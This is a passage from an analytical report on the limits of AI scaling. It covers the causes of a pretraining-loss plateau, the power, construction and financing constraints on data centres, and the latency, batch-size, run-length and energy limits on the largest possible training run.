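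Magic attributes its gain to more efficient algorithms, which could mean better data, better models, or both. In Patel and Han's small experiments, data mattered more. They warn that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text proved to be of limited use, because filtering can improve a fixed collection of text only so far, but they say they have no particular reason to expect synthetic text to fall short.

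The cost of serving large models fits the timing better, because it limited model size most before racks of 72 linked chips replaced smaller servers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months, and the models it kept selling had higher losses and were probably much smaller. Serving costs explain a plateau in released models without any failure of scaling. They cannot be the full explanation in 2026, however, because Anthropic reached its lower losses with less training compute than outsiders had assumed.

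Failed training runs could have produced the same plateau. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI solved the problem, gw argues, it could apply two years of research at once, using chips that had also accumulated. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months later. A very large run usually takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another increase in scale.

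gw presents this as the explanation others must beat, not as an established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It has the advantage of explaining both the stall and the speed of the recovery. The possible underperformance of GPT-4.5 also fits. What gw cannot show from outside is why the earlier attempts failed, and a shortage of good data could be one of the reasons.

RL was producing faster gains, which gave developers another reason to neglect pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining had become boring rather than stuck, while most attention went to RL and to the software that lets models act as agents. RL started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase that share very quickly at first. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treats this rapid growth as a one-time gain that ends when RL uses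 about as much compute as pretraining. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole training budget, and better pretraining becomes attractive again. This would explain a return to pretraining in 2026, although nobody has published how developers divided their staff and chips between the two.

AI-assisted research could explain the later fall but not the stall, because AI models were much less useful to researchers in 2024. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast. That is close to the change in Anthropic's curve but too small to produce METR's sevenfold change by itself.

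The timing of gains in ability gives some reason to doubt that AI assistance sped up progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger notes that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of abilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. The pattern looks more like a one-time gain from large-scale RL, which the two companies made at different times. But this argument concerns abilities, and RL does not affect pretraining loss, so AI assistance could still have contributed to the fall in loss.

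Losses over the next year should help distinguish a backlog from a lasting acceleration. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, this would take almost a year and a half. A backlog can be used only once, so a slowdown during 2027 would favour gw's explanation. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to it, which would make the two causes harder to tell apart.

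### Progress while the loss stood still

AI models kept improving in these years, even if pretraining had reached a limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, according to 机器之心, although their pretraining losses differed by no more than 0.002. The three Sonnets with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

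GPT-4.5 scored 137, 12 points less than o3, even though its loss was 0.026 lower. This is probably because OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale RL, which taught it to reason at length before answering. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in their best internal ones, so comparisons across companies are less reliable than comparisons within one.

These examples could be unusual, but Ivanov found a similar pattern in his 19 models. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best published models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace was possible without any improvement in loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' models, which are not public.

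AI capabilities improved faster during the plateau, although the large gains from RL were uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, shows a steady trend. Those tasks allow a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on such conditions.

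The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before but METR found no corresponding break in ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed that benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts a single token and how well it uses a long series of tokens. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved at using long series during the plateau and at predicting single tokens afterwards, so their scores could rise smoothly throughout. That would explain why neither the stall nor the recovery is visible in the scores.

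### Diagnosing a limit while it is happening

At the end of 2025, someone who could see OpenAI's full loss curve would have seen almost no progress for nearly three years, apart from one expensive model that the company had stopped selling through its API. That would have looked like strong evidence of a limit, but within months it would have been misleading. The length of a plateau is weak evidence of its cause unless one knows what the developer tried during it.

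The missing information exists inside the companies. Raschka asks for the loss plotted against training compute instead of time, which would show whether the 2026 models were larger runs or better ones. Other measurements would test the remaining explanations:

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Too little text | Unique tokens in each run, and the loss when the same recipe gets new text |
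| Serving cost | Size and loss of models the company trained but did not sell |
| Failed runs and a backlog | Losses of abandoned runs compared with the company's own predictions |
| Effort moved to RL | Pretraining's share of research compute in each year |
| AI-assisted research | Compute needed to reach a fixed loss before and after researchers adopted coding agents |
| Measurement artifact | Loss per byte for the same models on several kinds of new text |

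In early 2025, outsiders could see that o1 and o3 were advancing rapidly while GPT-4.5 looked disappointing for its price. This showed that developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. A company in that position will spend less on pretraining whether or not pretraining still works.

Sutskever was right that the supply of human text is finite and grows slowly. But that supply limits scaling only once developers have used it up, and better methods change the scale at which that happens. In December 2024, the leading estimate put the median date for running out at 2028. The shortage he described was therefore a reasonable forecast, but it was a poor explanation for disappointing models that year.

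## How do electricity, construction time and money limit growth in compute?

OpenAI's computing power kept growing while its pretraining loss stayed flat. According to Epoch AI, the data centres it rents could draw 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. A developer expanding on this scale needs chips, electricity, buildings and tens of billions of dollars, and any of these can be delayed.

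### How much power a cluster needs

Less than half of a data centre's power goes to the AI chips. To estimate the total, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the chips' power by two factors. The first, 1.74, covers the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The second, 1.2 to 1.4, covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply.

Each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which can draw about 1,200 watts each. With the higher cooling factor, one building needs:

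- 50,000 × 1,200 W = 60 megawatts (MW) for the chips
- 60 MW × 1.74 = 104 MW for all the computing equipment, known as IT power
- 104 MW × 1.4 = 146 MW for the whole building

Epoch AI compared six estimates of how much power each of these buildings needs, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. All eight buildings together need almost 1.2 GW.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on about 25,000 A100s that drew up to 400 watts each. With the same overheads, that cluster would have needed 24 MW. Servers of that generation used a larger share of their power outside the chips, so it probably needed closer to 30 MW. Abilene therefore needs about 40 times as much power, but its chips together can do roughly 130 times as many operations per second, because newer chips do more operations for the same energy.

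Energy efficiency has not improved fast enough to stop power demand from rising. Since 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months and its power every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026, the largest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its IT power as 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

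### Why larger projects take longer

xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Projects of that size usually take one to two years. Among the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Even after a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

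Larger investments also run into slower steps further back in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning to use, at each level of spending:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
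| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argued that this would slow growth even if investors had plenty of money. Because the returns are uncertain, investors would rather pay for one expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so longer construction delays each decision. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with lengthening lead times it would take until about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if developers took chips from other uses.

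So far, investors have not waited. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, so both companies are expanding faster than Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. They have grown this fast by signing contracts for each expansion before the previous one opens. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had about $895 billion of compute commitments, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

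Signing contracts early doesn't speed up construction, and growth in Anthropic's planned capacity slows each year. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, gives the company's capacity as 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, which is growth of 3.6-fold, then 1.9-fold, then about 1.6-fold. Anthropic may still add capacity for the later years, but we would expect this slowdown if lead times were getting longer.

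### Waiting for the grid

The largest countries can generate enough electricity for AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average generating capacity in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in Britain.

The harder problem is delivering that power to a particular site by a particular date. A one-gigawatt data centre can add as much demand as a city at a single point on the grid. Before connecting it, the grid operator has to check that existing lines and power stations can meet the extra demand at the busiest hour of the year. The operator may then have to build new lines and substations, which can take longer than building the data centre.

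The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of 19 November 2026 includes *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which is based on governments' stated policies. In this scenario, the world's data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as now, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The 2030 total is equivalent to an average of 114 GW.

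The IEA says growth is being held back by delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect them all to be built. Some may be duplicates, since a developer can apply for power in several places and build in only one.

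### What the workarounds cost

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has seven American sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three will have their own gas plants, which should save time but raise costs. For its second Colossus site, in Memphis, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

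On-site power can be worth the extra cost because idle chips are so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for computing equipment. The Information reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost as high as $50 billion. If the computing equipment lasts five years, leaving it unused for one year wastes about $5 billion. A year's electricity for the same site would cost roughly $0.8 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even at twice the normal price, on-site power would cost far less than a year's delay.

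On-site gas brings new dependencies, however. Turbines are in short supply, and a gas plant needs a pipeline, which regulators can refuse.

Developers can also spread their chips over several smaller sites. The cloud company Fluidstack is leasing five data centres for Anthropic, each with 168 to 430 MW of IT power, for a total of 1.43 GW. Different companies can build them at the same time, using power connections they already control. The sites don't need a fast link between them to serve users or run separate experiments.

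A single training run is harder to divide. With data parallelism, the sites must exchange gradients at every update. For a model with a trillion parameters, 16-bit gradients take up 2 TB and take 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit per second, during which the chips may be idle. Ten times the bandwidth cuts this to 1.6 seconds, but the developer must pay for the fibre and for storing the model at every site.

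### Spending more than the business brings in

The big cloud companies' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at nearly $700 billion and notes that some of the money goes to future capacity and to maintaining existing systems.

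Until recently, these companies could pay for expansion out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet already spent $5.9 billion more than it took in during the second quarter, the first time it had done so, according to 龙 in *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027 of $1.2 trillion in capital spending against $1.1 trillion in operating cash flow. Goldman expects the companies to borrow more than $400 billion, presumably because they also need cash for other purposes.

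Lenders became more cautious in October. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing "fear and exasperation" among them. On October 14th, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by more than 15%, and the yield on some of its bonds rose above 15%. The analyst Gil Luria said CoreWeave could no longer borrow at 9%, and that even 9% made no sense for a business earning 5% on its investments. The chief executive of Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, called capital the industry's biggest constraint.

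Safer borrowers have to pay more too. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the highest-rated data centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November. The effect on a project depends on the borrower. For $1 billion repaid in equal instalments over five years, the annual payment is $231 million at 5% interest, $244 million at 7% and $298 million at 15%. Going from 5% to 7% raises payments by 6%, which would not stop a profitable project, but going to 15% raises them by almost 30%, which could.

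On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall partly to financing and uncertain returns on AI spending. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

### Can revenue keep up?

Capital spending on AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate unless AI also earns far more. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output.

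Nesov made a similar argument about single training systems in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He estimated that the largest system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought investors would refuse to fund without a transformative commercial success. If spending per system then stopped growing, compute per system would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. A commenter suggested 1.56-fold, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would probably fall.

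One counterargument is that revenue has been growing even faster than spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Parekh reports quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, while Josh You estimates Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute at nearly $10 billion.

Lenders had lent against that growth before it happened. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it in early 2026. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promises to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. So investors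 would lend on Anthropic's promise alone, but they lent much more when an established company shared the risk. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for Fluidstack's five data centres, with similar support from Google.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. The events of October weaken that conclusion for smaller companies such as CoreWeave. Nvidia has also said its support for these companies will be "disciplined and selective". But two weeks after shares fell in November, Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, so investors were still willing to finance a leading developer.

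But revenue must keep growing quickly. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for compute over the next 12 months, according to Patience. Four quarters of revenue at $16.8 billion each would bring in about $67 billion, which would not cover that bill.

### Which projects have stalled?

The Week's *Data centers* (2026), Epoch AI and Patience describe several projects that have already run into trouble, though not always because they lacked power or money.

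| Project | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Stargate) | Oracle gave formal notice to protect itself against delay or cancellation | State regulators blocked a gas pipeline |
| Two Google data centres in Finland | Google halted work | Environmental review after local opposition |
| Microsoft data centre in Michigan | Its future became uncertain | Delays in local permits |
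| Second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin | Microsoft paused construction in January 2025 | None given |
| Expansion at Abilene | OpenAI withdrew | It moved the capacity to other sites |
| Lambda's $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic | Anthropic may cancel | Lambda missed a lease deadline |
| Nscale's contract with Anthropic, worth up to $44.6 billion | Depends on future financing | Nscale has not found the money |

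Project Jupiter is the clearest example of power supply delaying a large AI site. The site was supposed to supply 2.2 GW, almost a quarter of Stargate's planned total. Its developer planned on-site gas plants to limit the load on the local grid, but these needed a pipeline. In Finland and Michigan, by contrast, the immediate obstacle was permission to build.

A cancelled plan does not always reduce total computing power. After OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so the capacity may still be built.

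The evidence that finance limits growth is weaker so far, because the Lambda and Nscale contracts are at risk but have not been cancelled. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that can be terminated or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027. If lenders refuse to finance these projects, Anthropic will lose little capacity in 2026 but could lose a great deal later.

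Other warnings are still forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of their planned data centre capacity in the near term. First-time developers are building almost half of the American projects, which makes the promised completion dates less reliable. The roughly two-decade slowdown that Nesov describes would begin only around 2029 and depends on how much revenue AI companies earn before then.

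## How large could a single training run become?

Even with unlimited chips, text, electricity and money, a developer could not finish a training run of unlimited size by a given date. Training is a series of updates, in each of which the model processes a batch of text and the training program then adjusts the parameters. The updates must happen in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Within an update, results pass through the layers one after another, forward and then backward, and each layer adds a delay of some microseconds while chips start their calculations and exchange results. These delays limit the number of updates that can be completed in a run of fixed length.

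GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In batches of 4 million tokens, that takes 75,000 updates. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates a delay of about 9 microseconds for each of four steps per layer. That adds up to about 3.5 milliseconds per update, or a little over four minutes for the whole run. With that batch size and those delays, no number of chips could train GPT-3 any faster. This minimum is too short to be an obstacle for GPT-3, but it grows with scale because larger models need more text and usually have more layers.

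### The critical batch size

A developer can reduce the number of updates by using more text in each one, but this works only up to a point. The training program uses a batch to estimate the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would lower the loss. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so doubling its size makes the update much better. A very large batch already gives almost the right direction, and doubling it changes little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the improvement in loss from one update with batch size B:

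ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL_max is the improvement from an update that uses a perfect estimate of the gradient. B_noise, the noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the square of the average gradient. When the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, an update achieves 9% of the maximum improvement, and doubling the batch raises this to 17%. When the batch is ten times the noise scale, doubling it raises the figure only from 91% to 95%.

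Over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between the number of updates S and the amount of data E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum data (E_min) divided by the minimum number of updates (S_min), and it should be close to the noise scale. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data. Getting within 10% of the minimum number of updates would take 11 times the minimum data.

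McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game steps for the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose during training because the average gradient shrinks relative to the noise as a model improves. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory no longer describes pretraining, but it too finds that useful batch sizes rise as the loss falls.

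Researchers reached this limit with BERT, an early language model. Its developers mostly used batches of 65,000 tokens. A later team used batches of up to 4 million tokens and cut training from three days to 76 minutes, but doubling the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million brought no further speedup. *Power Lines* (2025) estimates that the critical batch size for that amount of text is about 12 million tokens.

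Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, tested what makes the critical batch size grow, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with the most efficient batch size. McCandlish and colleagues used a threshold about five times as high. The critical batch size rose by only about 20% for a tenfold larger model trained on the same text, but it roughly tripled with ten times as much text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports the same pattern.

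*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates the critical batch size, in tokens, as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 36 million tokens per batch, although this extrapolates from runs of about 25 billion tokens or less. If the formula holds, training on ten times as much text at the critical batch size would still take 3.4 times as many updates.

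Changes in training method can reduce the number of updates needed. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes training models with 1 billion parameters in 43% fewer updates, without increasing the loss, by enlarging the batch as training progressed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon, a newer optimizer, remains more data-efficient than Adam even above the critical batch size. Optimizers that also measure how the gradient changes might allow much larger batches, but it is unclear whether they would be practical for the largest models.

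### The latency limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these delays into an estimate of the largest possible run. Their simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or four per layer in each update. On an A100, they found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, and they doubled this to allow for communication between chips. For a dense model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run, the calculation is:

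- 400 steps of 9 microseconds take 3.6 milliseconds per update.
- Three months has room for 2.2 billion updates.
- At 4 million tokens each, the model reads 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 440 trillion parameters.
- By C ≈ 6ND, the run takes 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A training run this large would use more than 200,000 times 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. It would also need 29 times the estimated usable stock of human text, so a developer relying on that text would run out long before delays stopped it.

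In general, if b is the batch size in tokens, t the length of the run, n the number of layers and τ the delay per step, the largest model and its training compute are

N = b·t / (80·n·τ) and C = 120·N²

Compute depends on the square of every assumption, which makes the answer very uncertain:

| Changed assumption | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 × 10³¹ |
| Batches of 40 million tokens | 2.3 × 10³³ |
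| 200 layers | 5.8 × 10³⁰ |
| Delay of 33 microseconds | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds | 2.3 × 10³³ |
| Run of nine months | 2.1 × 10³² |

The 33-microsecond figure comes from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which measured a single exchange of results on a cluster that was serving a model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider 0.9 microseconds about the best that links similar to today's could achieve.

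A model with 440 trillion parameters would probably have far more than 100 layers, and its critical batch would be much larger than 4 million tokens. The calculation depends only on the ratio of layers to batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed stays roughly constant. If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek reported in 2024, the limit rises to about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run that large would need more energy than the world uses in a year. Combining Zhang and colleagues' formula with the number of layers in DeepMind's models gives about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But this extends the formula to more than ten million times as much text as Zhang and colleagues used, so it only illustrates how uncertain the limit is.

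Epoch AI separately estimated the limit for a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens. Those assumptions alone would raise the limit about 2,000-fold. But Epoch AI also assumed a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, instead of 36, and a number of layers that grows with the cube root of model size. Its largest model has 700 trillion parameters and, by implication, about 850 layers. These differences nearly cancel, so the resulting limit of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP is close to the other estimate. After allowing for slower links between servers, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

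Shallower, wider models would raise the limit, because halving the number of layers quadruples the possible compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss, and Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half the middle layers of trained models with little harm. But a model with fewer layers can do fewer consecutive steps of computation before producing a token. Nobody has established how shallow a very large model could be without losing ability.

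The limit for a mixture-of-experts model depends on how much text and how large a batch the extra experts require. If the text must grow with total parameters and the batch cannot grow, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token has a limit eight times lower than a dense model's. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph knew of no good measurements of either requirement.

### Why efficiency falls earlier

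Moving data between and within chips makes a run wasteful long before delays stop it from growing. To use more chips, a developer has to give each one a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Each piece is like a cube whose side is the length of the matrices. The arithmetic is proportional to the cube's volume, while the data the chip must move is proportional to its surface area. Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data.

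Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated all the ways of dividing the work and looked for the run size at which chips fell below 80% of the efficiency that one achieves alone. The table gives their results for dense models and three-month runs:

| Hardware | Efficiency falls beyond |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100s with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
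| H100s with all links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100s with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The newer H100 does slightly worse than the A100 because an H100 server does arithmetic about three times as fast but has only twice the bandwidth to other servers. Racks of 72 closely linked chips have probably raised the threshold since then, because fewer exchanges have to use the slow links.

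Beyond this threshold, each extra chip shortens the run by less, until at the latency limit adding more doesn't help at all. Cost would probably stop most developers first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Smaller models can reach the same barrier if a developer pushes hard enough for faster training. Min projected that arranging H100s for speed instead of efficiency could make each update up to 3.75 times as fast for a model with 70 billion parameters and batches of 1,024 sequences. Beyond that point, splitting the model further would give no improvement.

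Reinforcement learning (RL) adds another sequential process, in which the model writes each attempt. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that even with unlimited chips, writing time grows in proportion to an attempt's length. For the cluster in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, the limit for a single stream of text was about 205 tokens per second, mostly because each token required 122 exchanges between chips. At that speed, if every round had to wait for the previous one, about 32,000 rounds of 50,000-token attempts would fit in three months, compared with 2.2 billion updates in the pretraining example.

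The latency limit comes mostly from the present training method. It assumes that each update needs the complete result of the previous one, that the batch has a critical size, and that the network has many layers. A developer could avoid it by training separate models, which need not communicate during training, and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues did this to reduce the amount of text needed. But part of the delay is physical, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal takes at least a third of a microsecond to cross 100 metres, and only placing the chips closer together would shorten that.

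### Why runs last months and not years

A longer run has room for more updates, but a developer that starts too early commits itself to old chips and old methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best length for a run that must end by a fixed deadline. Suppose a fixed budget buys computing power that grows as e^(gt), where t is the starting date in years. A run of length T that ends at the deadline then produces total compute proportional to

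T · e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. A longer run would gain less from the extra time than it would lose by starting with worse technology, so a competitor that began later could overtake it.

If hardware improves at the estimated rate (g = 0.281), the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Including improvements in training methods shortens it to 1.2 years, and also including growth in budgets shortens it to 6.5 months. If the developer can add chips during a run, it has less reason to wait for a larger budget, and the best length rises to 10.2 months.

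Epoch AI later updated the calculation with faster progress in methods, at threefold a year, and hardware improving 1.35-fold a year. Together these make g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length:

| Length of run | Useful compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
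| 3 months | 67% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 3 years | 17% |

A three-month run takes almost six months less than the formula recommends and gives up only a third of the useful compute, which helps explain why developers often choose shorter runs. A post titled *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the formula against actual runs. A reply to the post conceded that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but defended an upper bound of about a year on run length.

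The formula assumes that a developer owns its chips and fixes its training method at the start. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity does better by waiting and then using many chips for a short time, but one that can adopt better methods during a run has less reason to wait.

Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI projected that they would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute will grow more slowly once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

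This limit is practical, since it depends on how quickly technology improves. If chips stopped improving but methods kept improving at the same pace, the best length would rise only to 11 months. If both stopped improving, the formula would allow a run of many years, and the latency limit would rise with the square of the run's length.

### The least energy a run could use

At an H100's peak efficiency, the chips for a three-month run of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP would draw about 2,100 GW. That is 18 times the average power the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The minimum energy needed per operation limits how far this power draw could fall.

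Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, arises because erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of physics preserve the difference between states, so the lost information has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The formula is

E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

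That comparison overstates the possible improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient the present kind of chip could become. It starts from a circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. About a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time, so an operation needs at least 30 switches, or up to 3,000 if control circuits add a lot of switching. Each switch also needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy, because otherwise heat would flip bits at random.

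Wires use energy too, and their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues optimistically counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and assumed that manufacturers could shrink those wires and lower the voltage.

The central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as many switches, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

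The table compares this estimate with Landauer's bound, assuming that every switch erases one bit:

| | 16-bit operations per joule | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
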